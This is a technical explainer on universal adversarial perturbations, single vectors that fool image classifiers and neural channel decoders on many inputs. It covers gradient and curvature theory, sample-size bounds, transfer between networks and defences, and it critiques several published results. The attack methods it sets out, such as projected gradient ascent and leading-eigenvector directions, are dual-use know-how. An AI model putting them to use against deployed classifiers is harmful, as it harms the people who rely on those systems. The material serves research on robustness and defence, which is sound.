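In their Theorem 3, the gradient may change by at most L per unit of distance. Let p be the length of the gradient's part in V. A step of length s against that part lowers the score by at least

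ps − Ls²/2.

If f(x) is no greater than p²/(2L), a step of length 2f(x)/p is enough to bring the score to zero, which is at most twice as far as with a constant gradient. Suppose also that the gradient's length is at least β for all but a share γ of inputs. For any budget r up to αβ/L, the share of inputs that the attacker can fool within V is then at least

P( m(x) ≤ αr/2 ) − δ − γ.

Their Theorem 5 suits networks that are close to linear, such as wide random ReLU networks. If the gradient changes by at most θ within the attacker's range, the factor α/2 rises to α − θ/β. The printed theorem has 1 − θ/(αβ) instead, but the proof gives α − θ/β. The printed factor can't be right, because with a constant gradient it equals 1 whatever the alignment, yet an attacker who can only move at 60 degrees to the normal of a flat boundary has to travel twice the margin to reach it.

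For example, suppose half of the inputs have an estimated margin of at most 1, and let α = 0.71, θ/β = 0.01 and δ = γ = 0.05. Theorem 5 guarantees that an attacker can fool 40% of inputs with a budget of 1.43. Theorem 3 guarantees the same rate only with a budget of 2.8, and it applies only if L is small enough.

When f is convex and the part of η(x) in V is never longer than α, a matching upper limit holds, and at most a share P( m(x) ≤ αr ) of inputs can be fooled within V. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the score drops no faster than the gradient predicts, and the boundary bends away from the input. An attacker can do better than the gradient predicts only if the score falls faster than its tangent, which can happen, for example, when the boundary curves towards the input.

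Dohmatob and colleagues tested the bounds on three networks with 784 input values. The first had a single hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons and random weights. The second had the same design but a trained output layer. The third was LeNet, a small convolutional network, fully trained to tell handwritten 0s from 8s. For each network, they computed the leading eigenvector from 1,000 examples and tested it on separate inputs. In every case, the largest eigenvalue was far above the others, and the fooling rate along its eigenvector rose quickly with the budget. The fooling rates along this eigenvector and in random subspaces both stayed above the theoretical lower bound.

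A correct lower bound holds whenever its conditions do, so these tests mainly show that the conditions are reasonable for small networks with two labels. They don't show that the gradients of a large image classifier have one dominant direction. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies the method beyond images, computing a universal direction from the same kind of matrix for neural networks that recover messages from noisy signals.

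### Why a direction is not yet a fixed vector

The fooling rates above are for an attacker who can choose a different vector in V for each input. If V is a line, the attacker chooses only a length and a sign, but the sign still matters. The matrix M doesn't show which sign an input needs, because η(x) and −η(x) make the same contribution to it.

For example, suppose that all inputs of one class lie in a slab, half of them close to one face and half close to the other. Their gradients point inwards, so half of the gradient directions are u and half are −u. The largest eigenvalue of M is 1, and the line along u has perfect alignment. An attacker who can choose the sign for each input can move every input out through its nearer face. A fixed vector of the same length moves only half of them out and pushes the rest further in.

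A single vector works if the gradients also agree in sign. If η(x)·u, not just |η(x)·u|, is at least α for a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs, the argument behind Theorem 5 applies to the fixed vector −ru. An attacker can look for such a u by averaging the gradient directions. The average is zero in the slab and has a length of about 0.71 in the random ReLU network. Such a vector still works only for inputs with positive scores.

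### Boundaries that curve towards many inputs

When the decision boundary is curved, a perturbation can work with either sign. In the ball from the last section, the surface curves in every direction, so a long enough sideways step and its opposite both leave the region. If the radius is 50 margins, for example, either step must be about 9.9 margins long. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that curvature in far fewer directions is enough if many inputs share those directions.

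Their Theorem 2 again sets all margins to 1. Take a vector v in a subspace S of dimension m and look at the plane that contains v and r(x). In that plane, the region with x's label must lie inside a circle that touches the boundary at the point nearest to x. The number κ measures how tightly the circle curves. The paper describes its radius as 1/κ, but the equation that it uses for the boundary gives 1/(2κ). If the condition holds for all but a share β of the directions in S, for almost every input, then some fixed vector of length at most

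(1/κ)·√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 1/√κ

changes the labels of at least 1 − δ − β of the inputs.

The proof again draws a vector at random from S. If v has length 1 and we move the input by ρv, it ends up outside the circle when

κρ² + (1 − 2κ)ρ·(v·r(x)) + κ − 1 ≥ 0.

The term κρ² is positive whichever way v points, and it grows faster than the other terms as ρ increases. The product v·r(x) may be negative, meaning v points slightly away from the boundary, but for a random v its magnitude is typically at most about 1/√m. The first part of the perturbation length given in the theorem compensates for this component, and the second part covers the sideways step. The averaging argument then yields one vector that works for most inputs.

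The table gives the length for δ = 0.1 and β = 0. The last column is the distance to the circle for a step at exactly right angles to the normal.

| Radius of the circle, in margins | Theorem, m = 10 | Theorem, m = 100 | Theorem, m = 1,000 | Exactly sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 9.4 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 169 | 63 | 30 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1,593 | 534 | 200 | 45 |

More dimensions shorten the guaranteed vector here, whereas they lengthened it in the theorem about normals. S now has to consist of curved directions, so a larger m is a stronger requirement. Curvature at a single point is also not enough, because the region has to stay inside the circle as far out as the perturbation reaches, which may be tens of margins.

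Curvature can help only up to a limit. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) points out that, at the boundary point closest to an input, the boundary can curve towards the input only if its radius of curvature exceeds the distance between them. With a smaller radius, some other part of the boundary would be closer. In the units of the theorem, κ can therefore be at most ½. Strong curvature can make a shared vector almost as short as the individual perturbations, but not shorter.

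### The test on LeNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for these common curved directions in a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest boundary point, where two class scores are tied, and computed the second derivatives of the difference between those scores. They kept only the part that describes movement along the boundary, averaged it over the 100 images, and used the leading eigenvectors to span a subspace. On 1,000 validation images, the average curvature in random directions from this subspace was strongly positive as long as the subspace was small.

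They then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to one fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needs to fool most images. These vectors fooled nearly 85% of the validation images. Their earlier algorithm for universal perturbations achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images.

We can estimate how strongly the boundary would have to curve to produce this result. If ordinary noise needs a length of about √d margins, which is 55 for CIFAR-10, the vectors were about 11 margins long. A purely sideways step of that length crosses a circular boundary if the circle's radius is at most about 61 margins. By contrast, the boundary of the same network was almost flat in random directions.

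Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled fewer images at the same length, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that curvature is the main factor. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for curvature, because the theorem about normals guarantees only universal directions, while the experiment tested fixed vectors. A random vector from the subspace of normals points away from the nearest boundary for about half of the images, so it would probably have done worse even if the flat model were exactly right.

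Other observations support the role of curvature more directly. The earlier algorithm does not use curvature, yet the vectors it produced for LeNet and CaffeNet lay along strongly curved directions. The curved subspace also contains many different universal perturbations. Those that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues sampled for CIFAR-10 were almost perpendicular to each other, with a cosine below 0.1. This would explain why retraining a network on some universal perturbations gives it little protection against others. The curved directions of LeNet overlapped with those of another CIFAR-10 network, and the decision boundary of VGG-16 was usually curved along a direction computed from CaffeNet. This fits the finding that universal perturbations transfer between networks.

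### Is curvature really the cause?

How easily an attacker can fool a classifier on an input depends on the input's distance to the decision boundary (its margin), not on the boundary's shape. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues make this point and describe the link between curved and vulnerable directions as a correlation observed in neural networks. For example, if an input lies inside a circular boundary of radius 100 with a margin of 1, a sideways step crosses the boundary after about 14 units. A circle of radius 1,000 is ten times flatter, but if the margin is only 0.05, 10 units are enough. Curvature explains why a vector can be short compared with the margin, but not why the margin is small.

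Adversarial training moves the boundary farther from the inputs and also flattens it, so the two effects are hard to separate. Defences that penalise curvature during ordinary training are more informative. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, these defences make networks about as robust as adversarial training does. This suggests that curvature contributes to vulnerability, though the penalty may also move the boundary farther away.

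Curvature is also hard to measure. Dohmatob and colleagues object that the theorem's condition is difficult to verify in practice because it refers to the boundary point nearest to an arbitrary input. Their own conditions use gradients at the inputs, which are easy to compute, but they also require a limit on how fast the gradient changes, which is hard to establish for a large trained network. In ReLU networks, the boundary consists of flat pieces joined at edges, so its curvature is strictly zero on the pieces and undefined at the edges. Experimenters estimate curvature by comparing gradients a small distance apart, which in effect measures a smoothed version of the boundary.

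Published formulas for the curvature also differ. Paiton and colleagues list several, including one they attribute to the 2018 version of the analysis by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which uses the second derivatives without dividing by the length of the gradient. Doubling all of a network's scores would double the curvature computed this way without moving the boundary. Omitting the division doesn't change the sign of the curvature at any point, but it gives images with steep gradients more weight in the average used to choose the leading directions.

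More recently, Paiton and colleagues examined two designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each with ordinary and with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. To measure curvature, they used a smooth activation so that second derivatives exist. Near the images, the boundaries of the ordinarily trained networks tended to have negative mean curvature, meaning that on average they bend away from the image.

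This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the mean covers all 3,071 directions along the boundary, while the theorem needs only a few. If 10 directions had a curvature of +0.05 and the other 3,061 had −0.0005, the mean would be negative, but the 10 positively curved directions could still support a universal perturbation. Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point they examined.

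They also found a tendency toward negative curvature within small subspaces chosen because the boundary was close. This fits the theory less well, but they chose those subspaces separately for each image, whereas the theory concerns directions shared by many images. Their measurements therefore do not show whether modern networks have shared directions of positive curvature, as LeNet did.

The same experiments show that a single image has many vulnerable directions. Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation of each image, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. In the ordinarily trained ResNet-50, even the tenth perturbation was no longer than 0.25 for about nine images in ten. If the boundary were flat, no vector perpendicular to the shortest perturbation would reach it. So either the boundary bends towards the image in those directions, the boundaries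 of other classes are also close, or the search missed the shortest perturbation. Having many vulnerable directions makes it easier for different images to share one, but doesn't guarantee that they do.

### Vulnerable directions also carry the accuracy

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that the few directions that make a network vulnerable to universal perturbations are also directions it uses to classify ordinary images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest suppressing the curved subspace during training as a defence, but this could also make the network less accurate.

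The curvature analysis was also applied to one class at a time. For a chosen class, images from other classes were moved to its boundary, and the second derivatives there were averaged. Steps along the most positively curved directions pushed images into the chosen class. For example, adding a faint pattern of diamond-shaped stripes to almost any image made one CIFAR-10 network label it a frog. Steps along the most negatively curved directions pushed images out of the chosen class, and steps along flat directions barely changed any class's score.

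Subtracting the pattern often had nearly the same effect as adding it, as one would expect from the curved model. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign of a pattern because contrast can be reversed in real pictures, where a bird against a blue sky may be black or white. Networks trained on handwritten digits can behave differently, since the contrast between ink and paper is always the same in those images.

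The response to a pattern also depended little on the rest of the picture. The score was roughly the sum of two functions, one of the component along the curved direction and one of everything else. A single vector therefore adds about the same amount to the class's score whatever the picture shows, which explains why it can work on many images.

To test whether classification depends on these directions, Jetley and colleagues kept only the part of each image that lay in a chosen subspace and measured the networks' accuracy. A fairly small number of the most curved directions often preserved most of the accuracy, while the same number of flat directions preserved little. Individual and universal perturbations both had most of their length in the subspaces that were useful for classification, and DeepFool needed much longer perturbations when they restricted it to other subspaces. The pattern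 was the same when they replaced the curved directions with the leading singular vectors of a collection of DeepFool perturbations. The directions of strong curvature and steep gradients therefore largely coincide in these networks, so experiments like these can't show which property matters more.

They also tested a simple way of discarding directions: shrinking ImageNet pictures and enlarging them again before passing them to AlexNet, which removes fine detail. They then applied perturbations that DeepFool had made for the unprotected network, at their original length and at five and ten times that length.

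| Picture reduced to | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Labels changed, original length | 5 times as long | 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 × 227 (no reduction) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 × 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 × 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 × 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

The perturbations lost much of their effect at their original length, but perturbations ten times as long still changed most of the labels, and even these had no more than about 2% of the length of the picture. An attacker who takes the resizing into account can do better still, because the network remains vulnerable along the directions it continues to use. The defence also lowers accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

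Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing a network's response to these directions must reduce its accuracy. Their experiments support this for networks that have already been trained, but a network trained differently might learn to use other features, or to respond less sharply to the same ones. The two ResNet-50s that Paiton and colleagues compared show how much difference training can make. The ordinarily trained network classified 95.25% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 1.91% after perturbations of length 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the first figure to 90.83%, raised the second to 79.93%, and reduced the curvature of the boundary.

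## How is a shared perturbation found from samples, and does it work on new inputs?

An attacker can't test a perturbation on every possible photograph, so they compute it from a sample and rely on it working on new images, which it usually does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet images to compute perturbations that changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images. Newer methods get similar rates from 500 images, although the standard statistical argument requires millions.

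### From the fooling rate to an average loss

The attacker wants the vector v within the budget that has the highest fooling rate. The rate itself gives no direction for the search, because a tiny change to v usually changes no labels in the sample. The attacker therefore uses a loss L(x, v), which rises smoothly as the network becomes less confident that x + v deserves the label it gave x. The goal is a high average over the whole distribution, but the attacker can compute only the average over N sampled inputs:

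F(v) = average of L(x, v) over the distribution of x,

F_N(v) = (L(x₁, v) + … + L(x_N, v)) / N.

Projected gradient ascent starts from a small v, computes the gradient of F_N and takes a step along it. If the new v exceeds the budget, the method replaces it with the nearest allowed vector, by shortening v for an l2 budget or clipping each entry for an l-infinity budget. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of the sample.

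A higher average loss doesn't always mean a higher fooling rate. The usual training loss has no upper limit, so v can raise the average by making the network even more wrong on images it already misclassifies. Capping each image's loss reduces this problem.

Some classifiers also contain steps such as rounding, which have no useful gradient. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, by Lei, Jalali and colleagues, handles this by averaging the loss over small random offsets to the input. If the loss lies between 0 and C and the offset to each input value has standard deviation s, the gradient of the averaged loss changes by less than C/s² per unit of distance, however many dimensions the input has.

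### Two early methods

The 2016 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues works through the images one at a time. If the current perturbation v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on to the next image. Otherwise, it uses DeepFool to find a short extra vector that takes x + v across the decision boundary, adds that vector to v, and brings the sum back within the size limit. It repeats this until the fooling rate on the sample is high enough. Processing the images in a different order gives a different vector, and five such vectors for GoogLeNet had pairwise cosines of at most 0.1.

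When the perturbation could change each value by at most 10 grey levels, the fooling rates on the sample and on new images differed by less than two percentage points for all six networks. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets needed only 64 images. They chose a hidden layer with output h(x) and approximated the effect of a small perturbation by

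h(x + v) − h(x) ≈ J(x)v,

where J(x) is the matrix of the layer's derivatives. They then looked for the v that disturbs the layer most across the whole sample. If we measure disturbance by squared length and use an l2 budget, the answer is the leading singular vector of the matrices J(x₁), …, J(x_N) stacked on top of one another. Khrulkov and Oseledets used an l-infinity budget of 10 grey levels and a different measure of disturbance, for which a similar iterative method finds an approximate answer.

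Their best vectors had fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50. Using only 16 images gave 56% on VGG-19. One likely reason is that each image provides a derivative for each of the layer's roughly 400,000 outputs, whereas a loss provides only one gradient per image. The method doesn't directly optimize for changing the label, which may explain why its fooling rates are lower.

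### Why the leading eigenvector, and why its sign is still open

The same approximation works for the loss. Let qᵢ be the gradient of the loss at xᵢ, and let q̄ be the average of the N gradients. For small v,

F_N(v) ≈ F_N(0) + q̄·v,

so the best vector of length r is rq̄/‖q̄‖. This answer includes a sign, but it is useless if the gradients cancel out.

Lei and colleagues derive another answer by letting each input have its own step length a along a common unit direction u. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the step raises the loss of xᵢ by at least

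a(u·qᵢ) − βa²/2.

The best choice is a = (u·qᵢ)/β, which guarantees an increase of (u·qᵢ)²/(2β). Averaged over the sample, this guaranteed increase is proportional to uᵀM_N u, where M_N is the average of the matrices qᵢqᵢᵀ. The best u is therefore the leading eigenvector of M_N.

The step a is negative whenever u·qᵢ is negative, so this calculation finds a universal direction rather than one fixed vector. As in the last section, the matrix doesn't determine the sign, so the attacker has to try both u and −u and keep the better one. Singular vectors have the same ambiguity, because v and −v disturb the layer equally in the linear approximation.

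### Gradient ascent and eigenvectors on channel decoders

In February 2026, Lei and colleagues compared the two approaches on neural networks that recover messages from noisy radio signals. They tested two decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT, with four error-correcting codes at three noise levels, using a million test signals per code. They computed each shared vector from 50 batches of signals. The table gives the average number of messages per decoding error at the lowest noise level, so smaller numbers mean a stronger attack.

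| Decoder and code length | No attack | Random vector | Shared, gradient ascent | Shared, eigenvector | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT, polar code, 128 | 1,400 | 610 | 98 | 58 | 8.3 |
| CrossMPT, polar code, 128 | 10,000 | 4,500 | 570 | 190 | 19 |
| CrossMPT, LDPC code, 121 | 17,000 | 3,800 | 510 | 190 | 30 |

The eigenvector did better than gradient ascent in all 24 combinations of decoder, code and noise level, which is surprising because gradient ascent maximizes F_N directly. A symmetry of the decoders may explain this. They use only the size of each received value and the pattern of failed parity checks, so reversing a transmitted bit reverses the sign of the matching entry in the gradient. The average gradient at v = 0 over random messages is therefore zero, which leaves gradient ascent with almost no direction to follow at the start, while the squared gradient entries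 in M_N don't cancel.

In the last row, the better shared vector causes 20 times as many errors as a random one, and individual perturbations cause about six times as many as the shared vector. The decoder still gets more than 99% of messages right under the shared vector, so that vector is far from a universal perturbation in the usual sense.

The perturbation limit that Lei and colleagues report, 0.1% of the received signal's length, can't be right for these results. If the noise in a signal is normally distributed with standard deviation σ per value, adding a fixed vector of length b can raise an error probability p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + b/σ). In the last row, b is about 0.012 and σ about 0.50, so the error rate could rise from one in 17,000 to only about one in 15,400. Reaching the reported rate of one in 190 takes a vector at least 5% as long as the signal. Either Lei and colleagues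 used larger perturbations than they report, or they added them at a later stage of the decoder. The ranking of the methods may still hold, but the results don't show that such small shared perturbations are effective.

### Fewer images, better methods

In 2025, Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared several methods on ImageNet, computing v from 500 or 10,000 images with a budget of 10/255 and testing it on 50,000 images. Their own method, dynamic maximin optimization, adds a step before each update of v that temporarily adjusts the network's weights, and then the images in the batch, to make the network more confident in its original labels. Updating v against these harder cases makes it less likely to depend on quirks of one network or a small sample. The table gives fooling rates in per cent.

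| Network | 2016 method, 500 | 2016 method, 10,000 | Plain ascent, 500 | Plain ascent, 10,000 | Dynamic maximin, 500 | Dynamic maximin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 48.7 | 84.3 | 89.2 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 97.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 15.9 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 86.1 | 88.1 | 93.3 |
| VGG-16 | 26.7 | 75.4 | 73.1 | 92.8 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| VGG-19 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 65.5 | 92.9 | 96.6 | 97.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0 | 57.4 | 18.9 | 90.3 | 83.9 | 92.9 |

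Their rerun of the 2016 method reached 55.0% on GoogLeNet with 10,000 images, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported 78.9%, so the table may understate how well that method works.

Plain ascent may have low fooling rates with 500 images because it makes too few updates, rather than because the perturbation fails to generalise. Twenty passes through the sample in batches of 125 give only 80 updates with 500 images, compared with 1,600 with 10,000. Measuring the fooling rate on the 500 images themselves would separate the two explanations, since a low rate there too would mean that the search stopped too early. The results for dynamic maximin show that 500 images can be enough.

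### Why the standard argument asks for millions

If the attacker chose v before seeing the sample, a few thousand inputs would be enough to estimate F(v) in any dimension. For a loss between 0 and 1 and N = 10,000, F_N(v) is within 0.014 of F(v) with probability at least 95%. The same calculation applies to a finished vector tested on images that weren't used to construct it. A fooling rate measured on 50,000 new images is accurate to about 0.6 percentage points, so measurement can confirm without a theory that these vectors work on new images from the same source.

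Predicting this success from the sample alone is harder, because the attacker picks v to do well on that sample. The usual solution is to bound the gap for every allowed vector at once. Suppose that v lies in an m-dimensional subspace and has length at most r, and that the loss changes by at most K per unit change in v. A finite set of at most (3r/u)^m vectors then comes within u of every allowed one, a count that *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) uses for network weights. Applying the single-vector bound to all of them, and allowing for the distance u, gives with probability at least 1 − η

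|F_N(v) − F(v)| ≤ 2Ku + √( (m ln(3r/u) + ln(2/η)) / (2N) )

for every allowed v. The table gives the N that makes the right-hand side 0.1, with Kr = 10, η = 0.05 and half of the 0.1 assigned to each term.

| Dimensions searched | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 143,000 |
| 3,072 (all of CIFAR-10) | 4.4 million |
| 150,528 (all of ImageNet) | 213 million |

The number of inputs required grows almost in proportion to m, so restricting the search to a small subspace greatly reduces it. The attacker must choose that subspace without using the same N inputs, for example by using a separate sample. But the methods above search all 150,528 dimensions with at most 10,000 images, at least 20,000 times fewer than the required number in the table.

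The bound is so loose because it allows the loss to vary independently in every direction. If the loss were linear in v, the largest gap would be r times the distance between the sample's average gradient and the true average. The expected value of this gap is at most rL/√N, where L is the maximum gradient length. With rL = 10 and 10,000 inputs, that is at most 0.1, whatever d is. This is the simplest case of a bound by Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random signs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) uses Rademacher complexity to bound such gaps in general.

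For the eigenvector method, Lei and colleagues prove that d enters only through a logarithm. The angle θ between the sample's leading eigenvector and the true one satisfies, with probability at least 1 − η,

sin θ ≤ (4√2 L²/Δ) · √( ln(4d/η) / N ),

where Δ is the gap between the two largest eigenvalues. If L = 1 and Δ = ½, roughly as in the random ReLU network with gradients scaled to length 1, an angle below 30 degrees takes about 6,400 inputs for d = 3,072 and 8,300 for d = 150,528. The theorem guarantees the direction but not its fooling rate, and if the two largest eigenvalues are close together it guarantees very little.

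Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, prove a bound for deep networks that does not depend on d, but it limits the damage a shared perturbation can do. They compute a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy on a sample under any shared perturbation within the budget. With 90% confidence, accuracy on the whole distribution under any such perturbation is at most about 11 percentage points below this minimum for a sample of 100 inputs, and about 3.5 points below it for 1,000.

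The proof avoids the covering argument by considering v*, the vector that does the most damage on the whole distribution. Because v* doesn't depend on the sample, the single-vector bound applies to it. The lowest sample accuracy that any allowed vector produces is at most the sample accuracy under v*. The theorem therefore limits the damage any shared vector can do to the population. It doesn't show that a vector fitted to the sample works on new inputs, because that vector could depend on chance features of the sample. No published theorem appears to explain why, for a deep network, a few hundred images are enough to fit a vector that works on new ones.

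### A pattern that outweighs the image

A possible explanation is that the shared perturbation contains a pattern the network recognises by itself, so the choice of sample images hardly matters. In their 2021 survey, Zhang, Benz and colleagues describe experiments that compared a network's scores for an image, for a perturbation and for their sum. For universal perturbations, the sum's scores followed the perturbation's scores more closely than the image's. Perturbations made for a single image did not dominate the scores like this. A universal perturbation designed to produce the label "sea lion" contained shapes that people could recognise as sea lions.

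Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their vector for GoogLeNet made the network assign most images to a few dominant labels, although the algorithm had not targeted any label. This would be expected if the vector adds about the same amount to one label's score on every image, as Jetley and colleagues found for curved directions.

Attackers can do without the original images. The survey lists a method that used artificial jigsaw patterns instead of ImageNet photographs and reached fooling rates between 65% and 91% on five networks. This would be expected if the photographs act mainly as background noise, because other backgrounds should then work too.

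The comparison of scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because any vector that sends most images to a few labels must change the scores more than the differences between images do. Its scores will therefore tend to dominate the sum whatever the vector looks like. The feature view is also compatible with the geometric one, since a pattern that raises one label's score on most images is a direction in which many images lie close to that label's boundary.

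### Transfer between networks

If networks respond to similar patterns, a vector computed on one should also fool others, especially those with similar designs. With 10,000 images, the vector that Zhang, Xu and colleagues computed on VGG-19 changed 95.5% of labels on the closely related VGG-16, but only 50% to 60% on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Vectors computed on four transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, changed an average of 40% to 55% of labels across five convolutional networks.

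Transfer between models can also fail almost completely. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four driving systems by adding the same pattern to every camera frame. Patterns made for one system had almost no effect on systems of a different design and a partial effect on those from the same family. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found a similar divide on CIFAR-10, where attacks learned against one ResNet-18 worked much better on other ResNets than on vision transformers. Those attacks compute a different perturbation for each image, so they are only indirect evidence about shared perturbations.

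Computing a perturbation on several networks at once makes it transfer more widely but weakens its effect on each. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports this trade-off for networks that analyse microscope images of tissue. A perturbation from that study also lowered accuracy by about 20% on a dataset that was not used to compute it, so shared perturbations can still work when the distribution of inputs changes somewhat.

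### Training against shared perturbations

An obvious defence is to train the network on images that contain a universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten such perturbations for the network VGG-F, added one of them to about half of the training images, and trained for five more passes. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before retraining.

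Later defences keep updating the perturbation during training. According to Zhang, Benz and colleagues, the shared adversarial training of Mummadi and colleagues takes about 20 times as much computation as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation needed in 2020 by updating the network and the perturbation at the same time.

Zeng and colleagues compared several defences on one small network with a large perturbation budget of 80/255. The table gives each defence's lowest accuracy under three kinds of shared attack.

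| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.03% | 26.46% |
| Individual perturbations, one step | 98.94% | 79.22% |
| Individual perturbations, several steps | 98.75% | 95.13% |
| Shared perturbations, one step | 99.20% | 96.68% |
| Shared perturbations, several steps | 99.02% | 97.50% |
| Certified training | 96.04% | 94.83% |

Training on shared perturbations did best here, but training on strong individual ones came close. Certified training, which optimises a provable limit on the network's errors, was the only method that gave a guaranteed accuracy above zero, at about 41%. The other networks might still classify some images correctly under attack, but this could not be proved.

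The paper labels these results CIFAR-10, but 99% accuracy would be remarkable for such a small network on that dataset. Zeng and colleagues also describe ordinary CIFAR-10 networks as severely vulnerable at 1/255, while this network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point at 16/255. The results look more like those for handwritten digits, so they probably overstate how well these defences work on photographs.

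Certified training usually guards against a separate perturbation for each input, which is stricter than necessary if the attacker must use one perturbation for many inputs. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) instead trains against a single perturbation shared by a group of inputs, and reports higher accuracy on unaltered images than earlier certified methods.

Defenders may also need far more data than attackers. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) proves that for certain normally distributed classes and a fixed l-infinity budget, learning a robust classifier takes about √d times as many examples as learning an accurate one. The proof uses only one fixed perturbation per class, so the extra examples are needed even if the attacker can't adapt the perturbation to each input.

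## How many inputs can one perturbation send to different chosen labels?

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, set a harder task than changing most labels. One vector v must give each of n images a label chosen separately for that image. For images x₁, …, xₙ and target labels t₁, …, tₙ, the condition is

k(xᵢ + v) = tᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

The same v might have to make the classifier label a cat as a tree, a tortoise as a plane and a house as a dinosaur. Fort calls such a vector a multi-attack. The attacker fits it to a fixed list of images, and it need not work on any others. A successful multi-attack is therefore not evidence that most images share a vulnerable direction.

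### What the experiments found

Fort searched for v by gradient descent on the average loss over the n images, treating each image's target as its correct label. The network was a ResNet50 with 1,000 ImageNet labels, the images were CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and the targets were random. In batches of up to about 160 images, every image had its target label after 200 steps. In larger batches, a larger total number of images reached their targets, but some did not. Fort suggests that the search then concentrates on the easier images.

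Several changes to the set-up affected the number of images that one vector could control:

- Higher resolution allowed more. With 1,024 images to choose from, the number of successes rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the resolution, judging by eye.
- Averaging the scores of up to ten small networks allowed fewer, and larger groups of networks were harder to attack.
- A ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels was easier to attack than one trained on the real labels.
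- Replacing the photographs with random noise of the same mean and spread made no visible difference.

The search put no limit on the size of these perturbations, and Fort describes the largest change per value as "still pretty large" compared with the usual limit of 8/255, even at the higher resolutions. The experiments therefore don't show that an attacker could control 160 images while staying within that limit.

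### The cell-counting model

Fort explains the results by imagining that each image is surrounded, within some distance, by N cells. Each cell is a region where the network confidently gives one label. Take a vector v that leads from every image into some cell, and treat the label at each xᵢ + v as an independent random draw from C labels. Then v hits all n targets with probability (1/C)ⁿ. With N such vectors to try, the expected number that work is N(1/C)ⁿ, which is at least 1 when

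n ≤ log N / log C.

Fort uses this formula in reverse to estimate N. Controlling 100 images with 1,000 labels requires N to be at least 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, and controlling 160 images requires at least 10⁴⁸⁰. Fort concludes that a defender can't deal with the cells one by one, for example by adding an image from each cell to the training set.

This calculation can't test the model, because N is calculated from the same success it is meant to explain, so any observed n would give some N that fits. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since universal perturbations send many different images to the same label.

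Part of the conclusion holds without independence. There are Cⁿ possible lists of targets, so if nearly every random list is achievable, the available vectors must produce nearly Cⁿ different combinations of labels on the n images. But there may be far fewer regions around any one image than combinations across all of them. Suppose each image lies near a flat boundary between two labels, and the normals to the boundaries at different images are perpendicular. Each image then has only two regions around it, yet for any choice of sides, the attacker can find one vector that puts every image on its chosen side, giving 2ⁿ combinations. Fort's formula would wrongly give 2ⁿ regions around each image. A defender could also block all 2ⁿ combinations at once by moving the n boundaries farther away.

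### A linear count

The flat boundaries suggest a different explanation. Suppose the scores at each image respond linearly to v. Changing one score difference at one image by a chosen amount is then one linear equation in the d entries of v. If the gradients of these score differences are linearly independent, a single v can satisfy up to d such equations at once.

For example, if the gradients at two images are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (2, −3) raises the first score difference by 2 and lowers the second by 3. If both gradients are (1, 0), any vector changes both differences by the same amount. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) point out in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* that a shared vector can't treat inputs differently in a single linear classifier, because the gradients are the same at every input. The linear count therefore holds only if the network is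 nearly linear around each image but has different gradients at different images.

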